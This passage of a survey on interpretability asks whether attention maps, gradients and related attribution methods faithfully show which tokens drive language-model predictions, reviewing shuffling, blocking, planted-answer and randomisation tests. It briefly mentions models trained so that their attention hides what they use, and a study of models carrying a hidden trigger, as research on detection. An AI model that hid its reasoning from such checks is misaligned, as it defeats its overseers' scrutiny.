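One example is a negative film review that the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original attention map highlights "waste", from "what a waste of time". A search for alternative weights found a set that highlights "was" instead and gives the same probability. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

Because the model was already so confident, a small rise in probability, from 0.010 to 0.016, increases the decision score by 0.48. A test that limits the change in probability is therefore lenient towards confident predictions.

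The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only maps fairly similar to the original. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes indicate the disease almost conclusively, so the model has to attend to them.

### The argument in steps

The case against attention maps can be set out like this:

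1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each token matters.
2. In recurrent models, they agree only weakly.
3. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
4. Very different weights often lead to the same prediction.
5. The substituted weights are as good an explanation as the original ones.

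The conclusion is that an attention map does not show which tokens were responsible for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either, and that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower their correlation with attention. But noise should also lower the correlation for the averaging encoder and make gradients and leave-one-out scores disagree with each other. In nearly all the datasets, those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Jain and Wallace also concede that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the substituted weights, and that a prediction might have more than one good explanation.

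### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence of weak correlation but challenge the rest. They object that Jain and Wallace altered the weights after the model had computed them, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would compute such weights. The IMDb reviews in their data average 179 tokens. By the counting argument of Brunner and colleagues, a review of that length allows at least 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the classifier's score, so it is not surprising that a search finds one.

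Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether these models needed attention at all. They trained versions with attention fixed at equal weights for every word and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so changing the weights could hardly matter there, whatever the words contributed. This undermines the premise that different weights should change the prediction, which holds only where the model depends on its attention. They dropped the news datasets and continued with the other four, one of which, SST, they considered borderline.

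They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to measure how much attention maps normally vary, which gives a baseline for judging the claim that the substituted weights were "very different". On SST, the maps were similar across runs. On diabetes notes without the diagnosis, they varied widely, so the extreme maps from Jain and Wallace's search were less remarkable. This variation also limits attention maps as explanations, because even though each map could be faithful to its own model, someone who retrained the model would get a different account of the same notes.

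The third experiment used the trained LSTM's attention weights, frozen, in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The last three columns of the table give the simple network's F1 score with equal weights, with the LSTM's weights, and with the weights of an adversary, a model trained to attend differently.

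| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and did better than weights the network learned itself. The adversary's weights did far worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence against the premise that substituted weights are as good an explanation as the originals.

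The experiment shows that the original weights pick out informative words, but it is weaker evidence about what the LSTM used, because the simple network is a different model. In the LSTM, the vector at "was" may contain the content of "waste", so attending to it can lead to the right answer. In the simple network, the vector at that position represents only the word "was". The adversary's weights would therefore be expected to perform poorly in the simple network even if the adversary relied on the vectors it attended to.

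To produce the adversaries, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, the training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, $\hat y$ stands for a prediction and $\alpha$ for attention weights. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how different two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. Since one set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text, this removes the freedom to choose new weights for each text separately.

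Adversaries were harder to find this way, and they differed less from the original for the same effect on predictions, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easily attention can change. Still, on IMDb, one adversary's attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its output changed by an average of only 0.022. Its F1 score was 0.905, slightly above the original model's. On SST, the divergence could rise to almost any level without hurting the predictions. But on the diabetes notes, raising it from 0.409 to 0.646 lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that these results should worry anyone who wants an attention map to give one true, faithful explanation.

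It therefore remains true that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients, and that models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions. But these findings don't show that attention weights are arbitrary. The unchanged predictions on the news datasets provide almost no evidence either way.

### An explanation and the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people use attention scores as one possible explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Suppose again that a prompt states the decisive fact twice. One model attends to the first statement, and another attends to the second and gives the same answer. Each map can be correct about its own model, but neither is evidence that the answer would have changed without the highlighted statement.

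The strength of this defence depends on what the map is for. If the map only has to be plausible, the existence of other maps doesn't count against it, but Wiegreffe and Pinter say that people then have to judge whether it makes sense. If it has to be faithful, they agree that Jain and Wallace's demand is reasonable. When a model can produce the same prediction with many different sets of attention weights, the weights alone don't show how its input is linked to its output. The defence therefore gives no good reason to trust the map as a guide to which tokens drove a decision, although it does rebut a bad argument for rejecting it.

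There is a further reason for caution, which is that developers can train a model so that its attention hides what it uses.

### Why shuffling often changes so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a simple reason for much of the insensitivity in recurrent models. The last step of such a classifier is linear, so its score is a weighted average of the scores that each word's vector would produce alone:

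$$D = \sum_i \alpha_i D_i$$

Here $D_i$ is the score the model would give if all the attention went to position $i$. In ordinary recurrent models, $D_i$ was close to the final prediction at most positions, and a weighted average of nearly equal numbers is about the same whatever the weights are.

A recurrent model might give the words in the hotel review "Lovely view but filthy room" attention weights of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.15. If the recurrent network has spread the review's overall sentiment into every word's vector, the five vectors might give scores of 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 for "negative". The weighted average is 3.06. Swapping the weights of "but" and "filthy" gives 3.01, and no set of attention weights could take it below 2.8. If each vector instead contains only information about its own word, the scores might be -4, -1, 2, 8 and 1. The original weights then give 0.95,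 and the same swap gives -0.55, which changes the decision from negative to positive.

In the first case, the model uses "filthy" but spreads the word's influence to every position before the attention layer, so shuffling the attention weights can't test that influence. Replacing the word in the text would still reveal it.

Tutek and Šnajder reduced the copying by penalising the network during training when a word's vector moved far from its starting vector. On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by 13.4 points without the penalty and by 43.3 points with it. The penalty lowered the score with unshuffled weights only from 88.3 to 87.1. Mohankumar and colleagues found a similar effect in erasure tests when they made the vectors at different positions less alike. The attention map in such a model still isn't guaranteed to be right, but its weights affect the output much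 more.

The effect of changing the attention weights also depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of recurrent models and measured how many points their scores dropped.

| Task | Original score | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDb reviews | 90.7 | 5.1 |
| Topic of news articles | 96.4 | 0.9 |
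| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | 41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | 54.8 |
| Translation of image captions | 31.3 | 29.7 |

In the last three tasks, the model has to find the part of one text that is relevant to another text or to the next word of the translation, and it uses attention to do this. When there is only one text, the attention layer computes a word's score from that word's vector alone, before the softmax. Vashishth and colleagues compare this to a gate that lets more or less of each vector through, and conclude that such weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because a gate can still determine which words affect the output. The task scores are better evidence, and they suggest that it was a mistake to generalise from sentiment and topic classifiers to every use of attention.

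### Many heads and many layers

In a recurrent model, information moves between tokens even if the attention layer is disabled. In a transformer, it moves between tokens only through attention, so changing all the attention weights should do more damage. Changing only some of them may have very little effect, because other heads and layers can carry the same information.

A shuffling test therefore has to specify which heads and layers it changes, and whether the attention weights in later layers are recomputed or held fixed. If the experimenter shuffles the weights in layer 5, the vectors that enter layer 6 change, and so do the queries and keys there, which may change layer 6's attention weights. Recomputing the later weights measures the total effect on the output, while holding them at their original values isolates the effect of the content that moved in layer 5.

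In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights in many heads at once in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's weights over many texts and used this average for every input. For example, position 7 might always give 0.2 of its attention to position 6, whatever words were there. They kept the rest of the model fixed and trained a new classifier on the model's vectors for each of six tasks.

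When every head used constant attention weights, performance fell by 8 percent on average. It barely fell when only the half of the heads that seemed least dependent on the input used them. In the smaller RoBERTa, the score stayed at 0.93 for labelling parts of speech, but fell from 0.91 to 0.87 for sentiment classification and from 0.47 to 0.31 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Better models lost more performance than weaker ones, so the result may underestimate how much today's models depend on their attention.

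Many heads already followed fixed patterns. In about 90 percent of the averaged maps, positions attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. A map from such a head looks much the same for every text, so it can't be used to identify the decisive tokens in a particular one. The new classifiers may also have adapted to the constant weights. Hassid and colleagues therefore show how well a task can be done without attention that responds to the input, but not whether the original predictions depended on it.

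Removing whole heads one at a time misses redundant heads, just as removing single tokens misses redundant tokens. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make this point in their review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They also cite a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the ones whose removal mattered most.

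A model can also produce different outcomes with nearly the same attention, the reverse of what Jain and Wallace found. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction 0.011 of its attention when it failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads and layers, which could hide a difference in a few heads. But no one could have told from these averaged weights which answers would use the forbidden word.

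### Blocking attention to an image

The clearest case in which attention patterns do matter comes from models that read images as well as text. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave four such models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. Two of the models were versions of LLaVA-OneVision and two of Qwen2.5-VL, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

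For each word the model wrote, the researchers added up the attention to all the tokens in a block of the input, such as the image or the puzzle, and averaged over heads and layers. They then subtracted the block's average share over all steps and examples, so that a block with constantly high attention wouldn't dominate the map. Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the numerical answer. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the peaks swapped places.

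To find out whether the peaks mattered, the researchers blocked attention to the image in two ways. The first, called lazy blocking, stops only the position about to produce the fruit's name from attending to the image. That position can still attend to earlier words that have already picked up information from the image. Total blocking cuts off the positions of those words as well. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly, as judged by another model and spot-checked by the researchers.

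| Blocking of the image | LLaVA 0.5B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, at the words before the name | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking the image during "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy, but blocking it at the next word reduced accuracy severely. The peak therefore came when the models needed the image. In both 7B models, total blocking reduced accuracy more than lazy blocking did, which suggests that some of the image's influence came through intermediate words.

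Without the image, the models often relied on language habits. The larger LLaVA model named a banana for 104 of the 179 pictures of strawberries. The smallest model used nouns from the puzzle, in answers such as "The fruit in the image is money". The larger Qwen model often denied that there was a fruit or an image. Sometimes a model corrected itself within a sentence, writing that the fruit was "not oranges" but "a close-up of oranges". The smallest model's lazy result was so low partly because it more often denied the fruit or used a noun from the puzzle, which always counted as wrong.

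High attention alone didn't predict these effects. In some models, the first token of the input received about 30 percent of the attention, yet blocking attention to it throughout did no harm in either of the two models tested. Blocking attention to the instructions just after the fruit's name, where that attention rises again, stopped the models from moving on to the puzzle. The share of responses in which the larger LLaVA model offered an answer to the puzzle fell from 83.9 percent to 0.2 percent.

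Gupta and colleagues also tried increasing attention. In a harder task, the model had to report how two objects were arranged in an image and how a caption wrongly described their arrangement. The larger LLaVA model attended mostly to the caption when reporting either one. The researchers then boosted attention to the image at the first word about the image's arrangement, and to the caption at the first word about the caption's. This raised the share of fully correct answers from 21.3 to 49.8 percent, while boosting attention to the image at every step lowered it to 8.6 percent. Together with the blocking results, this is strong evidence that attention to the right block at the right moment affects the answer.

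A peak in attention doesn't guarantee that the model makes good use of what it attends to. Attention to the puzzle peaked at the numerical answer even though the two models with published scores solved fewer than 4 percent of the puzzles.

### From a block of tokens to a single one

These experiments establish that the image tokens as a set drive the fruit's name, but not which of them do, because Gupta and colleagues blocked all of them together. An image may take up several thousand tokens. Their total attention doesn't identify the important ones either. If 1,000 image tokens receive 0.2 of the attention in total, one token could get nearly all of it or each could get 0.0002. A few patches showing the fruit may have been enough for the model to name it, and the patch with the highest weight may have been an attention sink.

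An experimenter can test a highlighted token by blocking attention to that token alone from the position that produces the answer, then comparing the change in the decision score with the change from blocking other single tokens. The experimenter should also report whether the remaining weights were rescaled to sum to 1. If blocking the token has no effect but replacing it in the text does, its influence probably reaches the answer through other positions. If blocking has an effect but replacing the token with another word does not, the position may matter more than the word, as with an attention sink. If neither has an effect, the token may still carry relevant information that other tokens also carry.

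## Testing a map on planted answers and on randomised models

In deletion tests and attention tests, experimenters do not know in advance which tokens a correct map would highlight. They can know this if they plant the deciding tokens in a text or in the training data. They can also destroy what the model has learned and check whether the map changes. Both approaches mainly test the method that produced a map, so the results apply to a particular map only if the test case resembles the case that map explains.

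### A secret message in irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues hid one sentence, 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"', in a long passage about unrelated things such as earplugs and islands. A system prompt at the start told the model to answer briefly from the document, and a query at the end asked for the password. After confirming that the model answered "Yin", they computed saliency maps for that token. Retrieving a password takes no inference, so they reason that a correct map should score only the system prompt, the secret message and the query. If $R$ is the set of tokens in those three parts and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, then

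$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The methods included the gradient's size, gradient times input, attention rollout, AT2, TokenSHAP, AtMan and Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD). TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from samples, AtMan changes the attention to each token and measures the effect, and TDD projects the tokens' internal vectors onto the vocabulary. The table gives hit ratios in percent and includes Zhang and colleagues' own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). Rollout appears only in a graph.

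| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 1,000 | Mistral-7B, 10,000 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gradient size | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 | 1.45 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 | 3.81 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 | 3.51 |
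| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 | 2.83 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 | 4.99 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 | 15.44 |

Zhang and colleagues report that hit ratios fall steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and that existing methods put over 90 percent of the score on irrelevant text at 10,000. The 10,000-token figure comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the distilled DeepSeek model, because the tests on LLaMA-2-7B stop at 4,000. The six existing methods in the table misplaced between 94.4 and 98.8 percent of the score.

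Much of the fall in hit ratio occurs because longer prompts contain more irrelevant text. Judging by the row for equal scores, the Mistral prompts had about 72 relevant tokens at every length, while the amount of other text grew about tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Dividing the relevant and irrelevant shares of the score by their token counts removes this effect. With AT2, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. By this measure AT2 separated the two kinds of token better in the longer text, even though its hit ratio fell from 20 percent to under 6. Gradient times input on LLaMA-2-7B did get worse. Its ratio fell from 1.7 at 1,000 tokens to 0.9 at 4,000, where the average relevant token scored slightly less than the average irrelevant one.

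### What the hit ratio rewards

The hit ratio depends heavily on how concentrated a map's scores are, which depends partly on the method's scale. Suppose 20 of a prompt's 2,000 tokens are relevant. A map gives each relevant token a score of 0.02, and the other 1,980 tokens share the remaining 0.60, or about 0.0003 each. The hit ratio is only 40 percent, even though every relevant token scores 66 times as high as every irrelevant one. Squaring all the scores and rescaling them doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the hit ratio to 98 percent.

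Conversely, a map that puts 0.90 of its weight on the system prompt and nothing on the secret message has a hit ratio of 90 percent, even though it misses the password. This could easily happen, because the system prompt comes first and the first position is the most common attention sink.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on how the tokens are ranked. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B scored 79.6 percent when tokens were scored by the gradient's size, 81.2 with AT2 and 81.7 with ABO, compared with 45.5 when every token had an equal score. The gradient's size had hit ratios barely above those of equal scores, yet using it to discard half of a prompt did little harm to accuracy. The two tests used different models and tasks, so their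 results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a method with a low hit ratio can still rank tokens usefully.

*TracLLM* (2025) scores its own needle test on Llama 3.1-8B by ranking. The method picks five 100-word passages, and the test checks whether they overlap with the planted statements. This suits someone who plans to read the top few passages, but it doesn't measure how the method spreads small scores over the rest of the text.

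### Checking that the rest is irrelevant

Zhang and colleagues write that the surrounding text has no causal influence on the answer, but they assume this and don't report measuring it. I doubt it is exactly true of any model, since other text competes for attention and changes the position of the message. Suppose 3,900 irrelevant tokens each raise the logit of "Yin" by 0.001. Their effects would add up to 3.9, and a map that gave them a noticeable share of the score would be correct.

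An experimenter can check the assumption with the replacement test. The decision score could be the logit of "Yin" minus that of "Vin", another made-up password. The experimenter replaces one block of the surrounding text with different text of the same length, then replaces several blocks at once, and compares the effects on the score with the effect of changing "Yin" to "Vin" in the secret message. If replacing the blocks moves the score by 0.1 and changing the message moves it by 12, the experimenter can safely treat the blocks as irrelevant for this choice of answers. The system prompt needs the same check. If replacing it doesn't change the decision score, any score the map gives it is an error, but the hit ratio counts it as a success.

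Zhang and colleagues found that much of the misplaced score in a map from AT2 fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". They conclude that existing methods measure prominence in the attention pattern rather than causal contribution. Attention sinks make this plausible for AT2, which is a weighted sum of attention weights. The explanation is weaker for TokenSHAP, which doesn't use attention weights and still misplaced over 80 percent of its score at 1,000 tokens.

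*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses labels from GPT-4o and GPT-5 as its ground truth. Each prompt has two segments, with the evidence for the answer in the second, and the two models mark the tokens there that are necessary to answer the question. These labels are more precise than a label covering a whole secret message. But as with human labels, the model under test may have used other tokens.

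### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO came from an experiment on a prompt with three messages, which gave the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin" respectively. The model favoured "Yin". Zhang and colleagues added a positive number to the pre-softmax attention scores of the tokens in the second message. As they increased this number, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to about 40 percent and overtook that of "Yin".

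To make a map, ABO gives every input token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$, which it adds to that token's attention score in every head and layer. It then adjusts the biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p_\alpha(y) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $p_\alpha(y)$ is the probability of the output token $y$ with the biases in place, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards biases that make the output more probable. The second penalises high biases, with a strength $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1, so only tokens that make the output more probable should keep high biases. After 50 to 200 steps, the biases are the scores.

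A high bias means that more attention to the token would help produce the answer. This may not match the effect of removing the token. If the model already gives "Yin" a probability of 0.99, the first term is only 0.01, and more attention can hardly reduce it, even if the message is essential. Adding the same constant to every attention score also leaves the softmax unchanged, so lowering all the biases together reduces the penalty without affecting the prediction. The objective therefore has no minimum, and the scores depend partly on when the search stops.

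Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 10 to 30 percent for ABO. In their results for a single output token, ABO's hit ratio is 7.5 to 24.9 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method, or 1.7 to 3.1 times as high. They designed both the test and the method, and the hit ratio rewards concentrated scores, which ABO's penalty is meant to produce. They averaged three runs and acknowledge that the search makes results vary between runs, but they give no error bars. At 10,000 tokens, even ABO put about 85 percent of its score on supposedly irrelevant text.

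The pruning test is better evidence for ABO, because concentration doesn't help there. With 95 percent of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B still answered 51.2 percent of questions correctly using ABO's ranking and 36.2 percent using AT2's. In another experiment, the researchers took 50 mathematics problems that a model had misread, chose the overlooked words by hand and raised the attention to them. The model then solved 45. This shows that attention biases can correct a misreading, but it is weaker evidence about the maps because people, not ABO, found the words.

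### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A planted message tests whether a map finds evidence in the prompt. One can also plant a rule in the model itself, by training it on data in which certain tokens determine the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT and an LSTM, using two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts and set the labels by one of three rules:

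- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers then verified that the models used the rule. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, the models' average accuracy was above 99.9 percent. Models trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Training on the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average. Results were very similar when the shortcut always contradicted the original label, which suggests that the models followed the shortcut over the rest of the text.

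With $k$ planted tokens in each text, precision at $k$ is the average share of them among the map's top $k$ tokens:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts and $G(x)$ is the set of planted tokens in text $x$. The mean rank measures how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find all the planted tokens. If a map ranks two planted tokens 1st and 40th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40. If another map ranks them 3rd and 4th, its precision is 0 and its rank is 4. The second map is more useful to someone who reads the top five tokens.

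The table shows precision on the shorter film reviews, SST2. Unless the row says otherwise, the integrated gradients explain a logit.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
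| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| The same, explaining a probability | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
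| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradient and differ only in how they turn a vector into one number. Taking the mean instead of the length lets positive and negative entries cancel. On BERT, this lowers precision from 0.99 to 0.41 for a single token. On the Wikipedia comments, the average rank rises from 1 or 2 to between 48 and 72. For integrated gradients on BERT, the choice of baseline matters almost as much, while using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 makes little difference.

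No configuration is best in every case. The length of the gradient found nearly every planted token in BERT but only about half of them in the LSTM when the rule needed two tokens. A method that finds an easy shortcut can also do poorly on a harder one. On the longer IMDb reviews, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but only 35 percent of the tokens in the context rule. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, and both architectures are now mostly outdated, so their ranking of methods isn't a good guide for current language models. Their procedure is still useful if one plants a shortcut in a copy of the model being studied.

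### When the planted token only sometimes decides

Those shortcuts determined the label every time, which makes them easier to find than most real shortcuts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker ones in GPT-2 by inserting actors' names into about 0.3 percent of the training reviews, with one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones. In positive test reviews, replacing the original actor with the actor from the negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent. In negative test reviews, inserting the actor from the positive reviews lowered it from 70 to 33 percent.

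The name therefore changed the answer in many reviews but not in many others. A map that highlighted the name equally in every review would get a perfect score for precision at $k$ but would be wrong about the individual decisions. To find out how much the name mattered in one review, the experimenter has to swap it in that review and measure the change.

An attention map could have revealed the planted names, but only if it came from the right head. One head in GPT-2's last layer attended more to the planted names than to random ones, and its output pushed the prediction towards the label paired with them. Eshuijs and colleagues identified that head by copying internal vectors between runs, so the map became informative only after this intervention.

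Planting a cause can also reveal high scores for features that accompany a behaviour without controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with a hidden trigger that makes them output French, and scores their internal features by gradient times activation. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even though changing it doesn't control the hidden behaviour. The paper therefore treats attribution only as supporting evidence alongside direct interventions.

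### Destroying the model's weights

A map that explains what a model has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways on image classifiers. First, they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new model to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the real labels.

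Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed however many layers were randomised. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, and an edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar pictures.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 8 and 10 and gradients of 0.3, -0.2, 0.1 and -0.4, gradient times input gives 0, 0, 0.8 and -4. With random gradients of -0.1, 0.5, -0.3 and 0.2, it gives 0, 0, -2.4 and 2. Both maps highlight the last two pixels because those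 are the bright ones in the image, but the signs are reversed.

This finding doesn't carry over directly to text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with BERT on film reviews. After they randomised the layers, the median similarity between the old and new integrated gradients maps was close to zero. Positive and negative parts tend to cancel when summed over a token's vector, so little of the input's pattern remains in the map. They averaged over only ten examples, but this cancellation is a good reason not to reject integrated gradients for text because of the bird image.

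### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map can stay the same when the model is randomised even if the method is faithful to both models. If an image contains a single handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map of the trained model highlights the digit. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, because nothing else is there, so the two maps agree.

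They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate models learned to name the digit or the shape. In another, two photographs appeared side by side and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, as the plain gradient did. Its maps differed between trained and random models, and the trained models' maps highlighted the right object.

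The evidence consists mainly of example maps, so it doesn't establish how often guided backpropagation is right. But it does show that an unchanged map on one task can't prove that a method ignores the model. I think the practical warning from Adebayo and colleagues still holds despite this objection. Someone looking at a guided-backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph can't tell from it whether the model has learned anything.

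For text, the equivalent is to use one review for two tasks, such as judging its sentiment and detecting whether it names an actor. In "Morgan Freeman is wasted in this dreary film", a faithful map should highlight "dreary" for the sentiment task and "Freeman" for the actor task, provided replacement tests confirm that each model uses the expected word.

Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that a map identifies the tokens that drive a model's decisions. A method that coloured tokens at random, using the model's weights as the seed, would pass because its maps would change completely whenever the weights did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the two randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

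### Recent repetitions

Researchers still use the randomisation test on image models, but they interpret the similarity scores more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the maps from one relevance-propagation method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. A measure that compares local structure gave only about 0.45 to 0.56 for the same maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites research from 2023 showing that similarity can stay high because some of the input's structure survives after the later layers are randomised. It therefore compares maps after randomising every layer.

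On language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the same idea to explanations of internal features. The researchers extracted features from the internal vectors of trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A larger language model described what each feature responded to and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. These predictions were about as good for the randomised models as for the trained ones. The result concerns feature descriptions, not token maps, but it similarly suggests that an explanation can fit a feature well and reveal nothing about what the model learned.

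Anyone with the model's weights can easily run the test on a token map by redrawing each weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance, recomputing the map for the same output token, and repeating this with several random seeds. Comparing the maps with and without signs matters here too.

Attention rollout could fail the randomisation test. In the earlier two-token example, it gave the first token more than 0.999 of the score after 32 layers. If randomising the weights made the second position divide its attention equally between the two tokens, rollout would give the first token $1 - 0.75^{32}$, or about 0.9999, so the map would look almost the same with or without training. The average attention weight on the first token would change more, rising from 0.4 to 0.5.

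## Following influence through intermediate positions and generated text

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the last position may put most of its attention on "Tower", even though the answer "Paris" depends on "Eiffel". The attention map can be right about that step, because by the middle layers, earlier heads have copied content from "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", where the last position picks it up. A position that holds another token's content in this way is a carrier, and a map that traces influence only as far as the carrier does not identify the source token.

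When a model writes out its reasoning, the generated text also carries influence from the input to the answer, because the model reads its own earlier words. If it writes "3 × 4 = 12" and later uses the 12, a map of the final answer will highlight "12", which the user never wrote. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that reason about images, therefore counts both an input token's direct contribution and its contribution through intermediate reasoning.

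### Activation patching

Activation patching can show where a token's influence travels inside the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt. Save the vector at every layer and position, and compute the decision score $D_{\text{clean}}$.
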